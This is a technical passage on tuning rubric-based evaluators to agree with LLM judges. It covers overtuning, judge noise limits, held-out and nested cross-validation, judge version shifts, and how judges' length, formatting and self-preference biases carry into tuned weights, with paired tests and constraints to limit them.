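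About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. In about 10%, the search ended with a configuration worse than the first one it had tried. These rates leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in over half of their runs.

The rates may not carry over to rubrics. Elastic Net, a form of linear regression and the tested model closest to a weighted sum, was the least prone to overtuning. However, the smallest datasets in the detailed analysis had 500 cases, and many teams have fewer scored outputs.

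When overtuning occurred, it was about a third smaller with 5,000 cases than with 500, and about 40% smaller with repeated cross-validation than with a single split. Longer searches overtuned more often, though this effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller.

### The limit set by an inconsistent judge

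Suppose two runs of the judge on the same outputs correlate at 0.81. Each score is the judge's average over endless runs plus a random error, and a correlation of 0.81 means that the averages account for 81% of the variance. An evaluator that reproduced those averages perfectly would correlate with a single run at $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 0.9. It might exceed 0.9 on a small set, but only by luck, because the remaining error is random.

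The limit on an evaluator's correlation with one run of the judge is higher than the correlation between two runs, because each run has its own error. An evaluator that correlates at 0.85 with one run isn't necessarily overfitted, even though a second run correlates with it at only 0.81.

Averaging $m$ runs of the judge raises the limit to

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho_J}{1 + (m-1)\rho_J}},$$

where $\rho_J$ is the correlation between two runs.

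| Judge runs averaged | Limit if two runs correlate at 0.81 | Limit if two runs correlate at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In the earlier example, running the judge five times would take 2,500 calls, fewer than the evaluator needs to grade the tuning set once. Averaging the judge's scores gives the search a less noisy target, but it also raises measured agreement without improving the evaluator. An evaluator that correlates at 0.80 with the judge's long-run average will correlate at 0.72 with a single run and at 0.78 with the average of five. Comparisons between evaluators should therefore use the same number of judge runs.

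Noise in the judge similarly limits agreement on pass/fail verdicts and pairwise choices. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated 29 comparisons 50 times each with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, so an evaluator that always matched the majority would agree with a single run only 86.4% of the time. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The pairs were deliberately close, and the order of the answers varied at random, so position bias caused some of the differences.

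Other judges are much steadier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977. That puts the limit at about 0.99, so repeated runs would waste money.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge more repeatable, but its scores can still depend on arbitrary wording. When Yagubyan rephrased the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the tested cases. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that a reliability figure depends on which outputs the judge scored. A team should therefore measure the limit on its own tuning set, using the exact prompt that defines the target.

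Averaging a judge's repeated scores also does not bring them closer to human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score student essays several times each. One or two runs were enough for stable scores, but the judges still differed systematically from human graders, and repetition only "sharpens a biased estimate".

### Setting data aside before the search

The simplest safeguard is a held-out set, chosen before the search and used once. If the team dislikes the result, changes the rubric and measures again, the held-out set has become part of the tuning set. This applies to cut-offs as well as weights. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) chose a threshold and reported its performance on the same 400 prompts, and warns that its result is therefore mildly optimistic.

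The split should keep all answers to the same prompt, and all outputs from the same source document, in the same set. Otherwise the search can fit quirks of a question that also appears in the held-out set. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when they tuned judges that look for errors in AI-written clinical notes. They assigned 65 medical consultations to the prompt optimiser, kept 47 for testing, and fixed the test set before the search began.

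A held-out set also has to be large enough to show a difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples.

### A rise from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten questions

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tuned an LLM judge for ChatInvent, an AI assistant used at AstraZeneca. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities, such as completeness. They tuned it to match the majority vote of five human experts, so the result concerns agreement with people. They took worked examples for the judge's prompt from 20 questions, then checked the new prompt on 10 others. Mean agreement, which counts a half-point difference as half agreement, rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

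Ten questions with four ratings each make 40 ratings, so the rise amounts to a net gain of five half-point steps. Even if five ratings improved and none got worse, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in 16. If eight improved and three got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. The evidence is weaker still because the four ratings of one answer aren't independent.

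The starting figure of 0.80 is also uncertain. Over all 30 questions, the untuned judge differed from the experts' majority on 16 of 120 ratings, each time by half a point, which gives an agreement of 0.93. The ten check questions may have been harder, or the difference may arise because the 30-question comparison used the majority of three judge runs. The gap between 0.93 and 0.80 is about twice the improvement from tuning. Granqvist and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept, and the method may well work, but the test is too small to establish that it does.

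### Nested cross-validation

A team with too few outputs to spare can use nested cross-validation, which lets every output serve in both tuning and testing:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups, keeping all answers to a prompt together.
2. Set one group aside and run the whole search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to compare trials.
3. Measure the chosen settings on the group set aside.
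4. Repeat this for each group and average the five results.
5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the final settings.

The average estimates how well the tuning procedure works, not how good the final weights are. With stored criterion scores, the five extra searches take almost no compute. If trials require model calls, a fixed list of prompts still needs no extra grading, because the same scores can be reused for every group. But Bayesian optimisation may choose different prompts in each search, which could require up to six times as many model calls.

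*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that nested cross-validation helps less when researchers only choose among prompts, because nothing is refitted from one group to the next. It is more useful for rubric weights, which are refitted each time. It can also be combined with a held-out set, as in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), which used nested cross-validation on half of 4,242 cases and reserved the other half for one final run.

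### Stopping early, shrinking and looking for stable settings

Early stopping ends the search once the remaining possible improvement is smaller than the error in measuring it. Where overtuning occurred in Schneider and colleagues' data, early stopping reduced its size by about a quarter, which they call a comparatively small effect. Stopping too soon can miss settings that are truly better.

Shrinking moves the tuned weights part of the way towards equal weights:

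$$w_k^{\text{new}} = (1 - \lambda)\, w_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

Cross-validation can choose $\lambda$. In the three-criterion example, weights halfway between the best ones and equal weights correlate with the judge at 0.676, compared with 0.684 for the best weights and 0.653 for equal weights, so they keep about three-quarters of the gain. Shrinking the weights lowers agreement only slightly when the tuned weights are right, because agreement changes slowly near its peak, and it limits the damage when they are wrong.

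Another option is to choose settings from a region where many trials did well, even if an isolated trial scored higher. Choosing the settings with the highest predicted mean does this, provided that the surrogate's noise level includes the errors that trials don't share, which are about 0.016 in the 100-output example. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier experiments on 118 datasets in which choosing by predicted mean helped, while reserving extra data only to choose the winner hurt, because it left less data for the search. But neighbouring weightings have mostly the same random error, so a whole region can score well by chance. Repeating the search on bootstrap resamples of the prompts shows whether it returns to the same region.

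### Weights that survive noisy scores

*Before the Rollout Ends* builds stability against scoring errors into the objective. For each coding task, it makes 200 copies of the criterion scores and adds random errors to each copy. Each score on the five-level scale has a 10% chance of dropping one level and a 10% chance of rising one level. The search then maximises pairwise agreement averaged over the copies. It changes one weight at a time from 12 starting points, allows at most six non-zero weights, and finally tries swapping criteria in and out.

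A weighting does well on this objective only if it still orders pairs correctly when individual scores are slightly wrong. This discourages putting all the weight on one criterion, because the added errors have a standard deviation of about 0.45 levels for a single criterion but only 0.18 for an equally weighted average of six. In least-squares fitting, adding independent noise to the criterion scores has the same average effect as ridge regression.

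The weights were tuned to match how well the agent's finished code did on tests, not a judge's score or a human rating. On 3,410 held-out pairs of runs, agreement with the test results rose from 66.41% with weights from a language model to 72.88% with the tuned weights. The gain may be smaller on new runs, because the data was split by pair and the same runs appeared in both the tuning and held-out pairs. In later training, the rubric scores agreed with the test results on 60.9% of pairs, though the agent's behaviour had changed by then.

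The ablations in *Before the Rollout Ends* remove other parts of the system, such as tie-breaking, but never the perturbations. The paper also doesn't compare its method against the same search on the original scores, so the gain could come entirely from fitting the weights. A team that wants to try the method can run that comparison on stored scores with little compute. It can also set the size of the perturbations by grading some outputs twice instead of assuming 10%.

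### When the judge changes version

Even a well-validated rubric evaluator matches only the judge version that supplied the scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Kendall's tau between versions was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. For all three models, two runs of the same version agreed more closely, whether the version was old or new. If a team had kept the top 30% of proposals, switching versions would have replaced between 37% and 59% of those selected.

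Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, and each calls for a different response from a team with a tuned rubric:

| Change in the judge | What the scores show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Scores shift but the order holds | Refit the score conversion or cut-off |
| Order | Outputs trade places more than between runs of one version | Rescore the tuning set and refit the weights |
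| Resolution | Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new version as the target |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. The average score alone would not have revealed the problem.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of outputs. A smaller check can catch a change in severity. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest, 19 points, would need about 100 essays. One judge became unavailable during the study, so a team should save its judge's scores on the fixed set before a replacement is due.

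Agreement can also fall when the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge can lose agreement with people as the cases it scores change, and a tuned rubric can lose agreement with its judge for the same reason. Rescoring the fixed set won't reveal this, so the team also needs to run the judge on a sample of recent outputs from time to time.

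## How a judge's biases enter the tuned evaluator

Larger tuning sets and repeated judge runs reduce random error but don't remove a judge's consistent preferences. If a judge gives long answers extra credit, it does so in every run, on both the tuning set and the held-out set, so an evaluator with the same preference agrees with it more on both sets. Tuning can add this preference through the weights if some criterion's scores rise with length. Errors can also enter through the criterion scores if the model that assigns them makes the same mistakes as the judge.

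### From the judge's bias to the weights

Suppose the judge's score for an output is

$$J = q + bL + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the output's quality, $L$ is an irrelevant feature such as length, $b$ is how strongly that feature sways the judge, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the criterion scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a method for combining the scores of several judges, use a more general model of this kind. In theirs, judges' scores depend on a hidden quality factor and on hidden confounders that several judges share.

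Let $c$ be the vector of criterion scores and $S$ its covariance matrix. Covariances add, so the least-squares weights split into two parts:

$$w_J = S^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(c, J) = \underbrace{S^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(c, q)}_{w_q} + b\,\underbrace{S^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(c, L)}_{w_L}.$$

The weights $w_q$ best predict quality from the criteria, and the weights $w_L$ best predict length from them. If no criterion correlates with length, $w_L$ is zero and tuning recovers $w_q$, however biased the judge is. Otherwise, tuning shifts weight towards the criteria that correlate with length.

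If the weights have no limits, maximising Pearson correlation or weighted kappa with the judge favours weights that reproduce the judge's biases, so a better optimiser just finds those weights sooner.

For example, take two uncorrelated, standardised criteria, accuracy and thoroughness. The quality weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Length has no relation to accuracy but loads 0.7 on thoroughness, because thorough answers tend to be long. If $b = 0.5$, the tuned weight on accuracy stays at 0.8, and the weight on thoroughness becomes $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.55$. The correlation between the tuned score and the part of quality that the criteria can predict is

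$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.55}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.55^2}} = 0.94.$$

The other figures in the table depend on three more assumptions: quality and length each have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the parts of quality and length that the criteria can't predict are unrelated.

| | Quality weights | Tuned weights | The judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
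| Thoroughness's share of the weight | 20% | 41% | – |
| Correlation with the judge | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Correlation with the predictable part of quality | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with length | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Tuning raised agreement with the judge but lowered agreement with quality from 1 to 0.94. A drop of this size can reverse individual comparisons. Suppose one answer is one standard deviation above average on accuracy and one below on thoroughness, while a second is average on accuracy and one standard deviation above on thoroughness. The quality weights score the first answer higher, 0.60 to 0.20, but the tuned weights score it lower, 0.25 to 0.55.

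The effect on a padded answer depends on why thoroughness scores rise with length. If the grading model scores padding as thoroughness, padding raises the evaluator's score, and tuning makes the increase larger. If the grading model distinguishes the two, padding gains nothing, but the evaluator still gives real thoroughness too much weight. The judge's bias toward length has then become a bias toward thoroughness, which a test that only pads answers would miss.

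When criteria correlate with each other, a length bias can also change the weight of a criterion that is uncorrelated with length. If accuracy and thoroughness correlate at 0.3, and length still correlates only with thoroughness, $w_L$ is −0.23 for accuracy and 0.77 for thoroughness. The bias then takes weight away from accuracy as well as adding it to thoroughness. A team that checked only the criteria correlated with length would miss the change to accuracy.

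### What sways LLM judges

The size of $b$ varies widely between judges and between features. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) measured several biases in five judge models. The judges compared pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie, such as the same content in plain prose and in markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text). In the table, a score of 1 means that the judge always chose the answer with the feature, −1 that it always chose the other answer, and 0 that it had no preference.

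| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias, which a lot of earlier work emphasised, was at most 0.04. The two small negative scores for length come from only 50 pairs and may well be due to chance. All five models are now old, so the figures are more useful for deciding which biases to look for than for estimating their size in a current judge.

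Judges might prefer markdown because it makes answers easier to read, which would be a fair reason. Soumik checked this by asking two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers like, but readability alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them and those other judges.

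When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five judges picked the longer, more complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so their preference for length was not indiscriminate. Longer answers are usually more complete, which makes a length bias hard to see in ordinary data.

Other superficial changes affect judges' scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues averaged scores from a panel of small open models, each with at most 14 billion parameters. Adding emojis or decorative formatting to an answer moved the average by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and adding a fake citation moved it by 0.33. These are absolute changes, so they include some shifts in the opposite direction from the one a simple bias would produce.

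Biases reach a rubric evaluator by different paths:

| Bias in the judge | Likely path into the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Length | More weight on thoroughness or detail, less on conciseness |
| Markdown | More weight on clarity or organisation |
| Position of an answer | None, if the rubric scores each output separately |
| Severity | The conversion from evaluator scores to judge scores |
| Favouring its own model family | Criterion scores from a related model, or weight on whatever that family does well |

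A judge's severity is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the weights. Sunkavalli found that the average scores of 12 judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale, although their correlations with the reference scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Rubrics tuned to the harshest and most lenient of these judges might rank essays similarly but fail very different numbers of them at the same pass mark.

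### What debiasing the judge achieved

Soumik also compared nine ways of running each judge, including an unmodified prompt, by their agreement with human preferences. The table shows the percentage of 400 MT-Bench pairs on which the judge agreed with the human label, for the five strategies in the paper's main results.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both answer orders | Five-criterion rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three combined |
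|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

Three gains are significant in the results table after correction for 20 comparisons: the combined method for Claude and Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. The paper's text gives the number as two in some places. Gemini Flash, a cheaper model, scored higher than the expensive ones at 71.0%, but this is the best result from many configurations tested on the same 400 pairs, and its interval runs from 67% to 76%. Adding a rubric to the prompt made little difference by itself.

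The combined method did not reliably reduce bias. It raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised agreement less but cut the preference to 0.49. A team that chose its target judge by agreement with people would pick the combined method, and the rubric it then tuned would be at greater risk of favouring markdown. Agreement with people averages over everything that affects a verdict, so it can rise while one bias gets worse.

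The gains also depended on the data. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Judging both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five models, by as much as 11.1 points for GPT-4o. The method records a tie whenever the two orders give different winners, and a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. Step-by-step reasoning did much better, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

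### Errors that the grading model and the judge share

The derivation assumed that the judge's noise was unrelated to the criterion scores. That assumption fails if the same model, or two related ones, supplies both the criterion scores and the overall verdicts. If the grading model misses a false claim, it gives the answer full marks for accuracy. If the judge misses the same claim, the two agree, and their shared mistake raises the agreement statistic.

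Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the judge's score adds errors with a variance of 1. A team can choose among three grading models for its rubric:

| Grading model | Correlation with the judge | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the judge, error variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Related to the judge, error variance 1, half of it shared | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated to the judge, error variance 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

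A search for agreement with the judge picks the related model by a wide margin, although the third model is more accurate. The risk of favouring a related model is therefore greatest when the search can change the grading model or its prompt. A search over weights alone can still favour criteria that the judge and the grading model misjudge in the same way.

Shared errors are common even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. That random baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company shared more errors than other models did, and so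 did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. Upgrading both the grading model and the judge may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to mark the others' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when it would have answered differently.

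Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for shared errors in the kind of scores that a rubric evaluator uses. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev score outputs on individual criteria. Jev is a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The figures are weighted kappas for the datasets with graded criteria. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

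| Outputs | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

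The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch also checked how the three LLM judges had scored the items behind Jev's 12 most confident errors on each dataset. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors almost as often (94.8%).

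Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes. Of the 72 confident errors on datasets with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. On four of the six datasets with a rater comparison, the judges matched the human label better than a typical rater matched the other raters. Noisy labels therefore explain part of the gap, but they don't explain why the models chose the same wrong level so much more often than expected.

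Models can share arbitrary tendencies as well as factual mistakes. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their definitions, then converted the scores back. The converted scores did not match the original scores better than a repeat run did in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the change affected every judge to some extent. If the rubric and the judge both use a scale from 1 to 5, a shared tendency towards certain numbers would increase their agreement.

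Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. Family is therefore a useful guide to which models share errors, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from different makers can still share them.

### Self-preference in criterion scores

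Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, and splitting a verdict into criteria doesn't eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as both writers and judges. They measured how often a judge passed an output on a criterion the output had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

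Some of the criteria were objective, such as whether a program passes a test. On that task, GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A ratio can be that large when a judge makes very few errors on other models' outputs. GPT-5's own mistakes might also be harder to spot, but the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 when the researchers compared outputs of similar difficulty, except in the easiest group, where it was zero. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were just above 1, and only two of the 12 were statistically significant.

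Results were mixed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. The reference was a majority vote of five models, not human labels. Compared with how they scored other models, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Both Llama 4 models had ratios well below 1. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, and it was also stronger for criteria that take points off.

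When the outputs, the criterion scores and the target verdicts all come from one model family, the grading model and the judge both overrate that family's outputs. They agree closely, but the tuned evaluator can rank the family's newest chatbot above a better competitor.

### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Teams sometimes check a tuned evaluator against a second LLM judge from another company. Agreement is reassuring only if the two judges don't share biases. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, warn that judges may agree because they all reward verbosity, formatting or fluency.

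*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among LLM judges predicts agreement with people. Five LLM judges and three people rated 1,182 answers about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between individual raters, so that each comparison is equally difficult.

| Quality rated | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
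|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high. The gap nearly disappeared for task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements. Task quality is only one criterion, so whether judges agree better with people on checkable criteria needs more testing. In a separate set of pairwise choices about community health, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people.

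Mukherjee and colleagues express these results as angles between score vectors, where the cosine of the angle is the correlation. Adding judges to an average brought it closer to human ratings, but with diminishing returns. They extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match a single person on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations. The predicted gap is small, with correlations of about 0.40 for the judges and 0.43 for the person on linguistic acceptability, and 0.43 and 0.44 on hallucinations. More importantly, averaging removes each judge's individual errors but leaves the errors they share. Averaging many judges therefore gives the search a steadier target, but the evaluator will also match their shared preferences more exactly.

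A shared rubric can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models. When each judge wrote its own rubric for a task, the judges' scores correlated at only 0.22 for one model's outputs and 0.25 for another's. When each judge still wrote its own scoring rules but under the same five headings, such as content and style, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

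Song and colleagues found that the average correlation between judges fell by about 62% without shared headings. Rubric tuning can be affected in the same way. If the target judge's prompt lists the same criteria as the rubric, some of the agreement comes from the shared list, and adding that list to the prompt can raise agreement without improving either score. However, the study overstates its result when it concludes that rubric structure accounts for about 62% of agreement between judges and that much of their consensus is an illusion. People who marked essays with different mark schemes would also disagree more, and the study had no human labels to show which scores were more accurate.

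In one of their examples, three judges scored an output that pitched an education start-up in China to investors and projected rapid growth from after-school tutoring. They gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections, but overlooked that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the researchers made each judge recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9. A rubric tuned to the original scores would reward presentation, and its agreement with all three judges would look like strong evidence that it works.

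### When tuning to a biased judge still helps

A rubric evaluator can be less biased than the judge it was tuned to match. Suppose length has no correlation with either criterion in the earlier example, and the judge's length bias doubles to $b = 1$. The judge's correlation with quality is then 0.67. The tuned evaluator's is 0.82, because $w_L$ is zero and regression treats the judge's response to length as noise. This noise makes the weights less precise on a small tuning set, but it doesn't push them in a particular direction.

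This filtering may be substantial. A weighted sum can't reproduce the unexplained part of the judges' verdicts, which averaged over half of the variance in Feuer and colleagues' study. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* treats all of it as implicit bias, but some is probably random noise, and some may be sound judgement about qualities the rubric leaves out. The filter removes all three, so a narrow rubric protects against bias partly by ignoring qualities that matter.

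Tuning to a biased judge may also give better weights than guesswork. In the original example, equally weighted scores have a correlation of 0.86 with the part of quality that the criteria can predict, compared with 0.94 after tuning to the biased judge. The judge's length bias would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.86 before equal weights did as well. The advantage depends on how unequal the true weights are. If accuracy and thoroughness deserved the same weight, equal weights would be perfect and tuning to this judge could only make the evaluator worse.

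Many judges may be good enough for this to work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that LLM judges are "broadly trustworthy in aggregate", despite their sensitivity to design choices. Song and colleagues' judges reliably scored reasoning models above instruction-tuned models, and instruction-tuned models above untuned base models. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference in criterion-by-criterion scoring than in direct comparisons of two outputs. When Salinas and colleagues selected judges for agreement with people, the best ones tended to have less position bias.

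Cao and colleagues' predictions worked about as well with the majority view of 19 judges as with each judge's own attribute comparisons, so the close fit didn't depend on mistakes peculiar to one model. It could still depend on mistakes that most of the 19 share.

The same data suggest that real judges may distort weights more than the judge in the two-criterion example does. The cosine similarity between judge-fitted and quality weights is 0.94 in the example, whereas the similarity between Cao and colleagues' judge-fitted and label-fitted weights never exceeded 0.70. Some of that gap comes from estimation error and labels that measure different things. But fitting to labels was unreliable with only 32 per dataset, so a team with very few labels may still get better weights from a biased judge.

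## Human labels, bias tests and constraints that limit inherited bias

A team that has to tune its evaluator to a biased judge can still limit how much of the bias the evaluator inherits. The methods that take the least work need only edited copies of existing outputs, while the others need human labels, usually between fifty and a few hundred.

### Paired tests of a single feature

A paired test changes one feature of an output that shouldn't affect its score, then compares the evaluator's scores for the two versions. A language model can make the edits, padding an answer with repetition to test for length bias or turning prose into bullet points with the same wording to test for format bias. An order test swaps two answers, so it applies only if the grading model or the judge compares answers side by side. Soumik mirrored the positions in the style pairs so that a position bias wouldn't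 be mistaken for a preference for markdown. A person should read a sample of the edits, because an edit that adds a useful fact should raise the score.

For a weighted sum, the average shift in score is

$$\delta(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma_s}\sum_k w_k \Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the average change in the score on criterion $k$, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores under those weights. Grading 100 padded answers on eight criteria takes 800 calls. The program can then calculate the shift for any weights from the stored scores.

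In the earlier example, accuracy and thoroughness should have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but tuning to a judge with a length bias raises the weight on thoroughness to 0.55. If padding raises thoroughness scores by half a standard deviation and leaves accuracy scores unchanged, it raises the total by 0.12 standard deviations under the quality weights and by 0.28 under the tuned ones.

A real team doesn't know the quality weights, so it would probably compare the tuned weights with equal weights. The shift under equal weights is 0.35, so tuning would appear to have reduced the bias, even though the judge's preference for length more than doubled it. The team needs to decide how large a shift it will accept, as well as check whether tuning increased the shift.

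If the shift varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1. The values of $\Delta_k$ also show which criterion causes the shift. If padding raises thoroughness scores, the team can add a rule that repetition earns no credit and grade the pairs again. But the test finds only the biases that someone thought to test for.

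### Penalties and limits in the search

The search can take the shifts into account in two ways. A penalised objective subtracts a multiple of them from the agreement:

$$\max_{w,\,\theta}\; A\big(s(w,\theta), J\big) - \lambda \sum_t \big|\delta_t(w,\theta)\big|.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the shift on paired test $t$, such as padding or markdown. A constrained objective rejects any settings with a shift above a limit $\varepsilon_t$:

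$$\max_{w,\,\theta}\; A\big(s(w,\theta), J\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\delta_t(w,\theta)\big| \le \varepsilon_t \text{ for every } t.$$

The table shows how different limits on the padding shift would change the two-criterion example.

| Limit on the shift | Thoroughness's share of the weight | Correlation with the judge | Correlation with the predictable part of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
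| None (shift 0.28) | 41% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 30% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0.12 | 20% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 0.97 |

A loose limit removes most of the distortion and reduces agreement with the judge only slightly. A limit of zero removes thoroughness altogether, even though thoroughness is part of quality.

A limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it is in the units of the score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shift in this example falls only from 0.28 to 0.26, and reaching 0.12 takes a $\lambda$ of about 0.55. A penalty is more useful when no settings satisfy every limit, since it still ranks the available settings. A team that can't choose either number in advance can use multi-objective search and look at the trade-off afterwards.

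When only the weights are being tuned, random search on stored scores can discard any weighting that breaks a limit. Bayesian optimisation needs a second surrogate model, which predicts the shift. The usual acquisition function multiplies expected improvement by the probability of meeting the limit. In the earlier example, candidate A had an expected improvement of 0.011 and candidate B had 0.015. If A has a 90% chance of meeting the limit and B has a 50% chance, the products are 0.010 and 0.0075, so the search tries A first.

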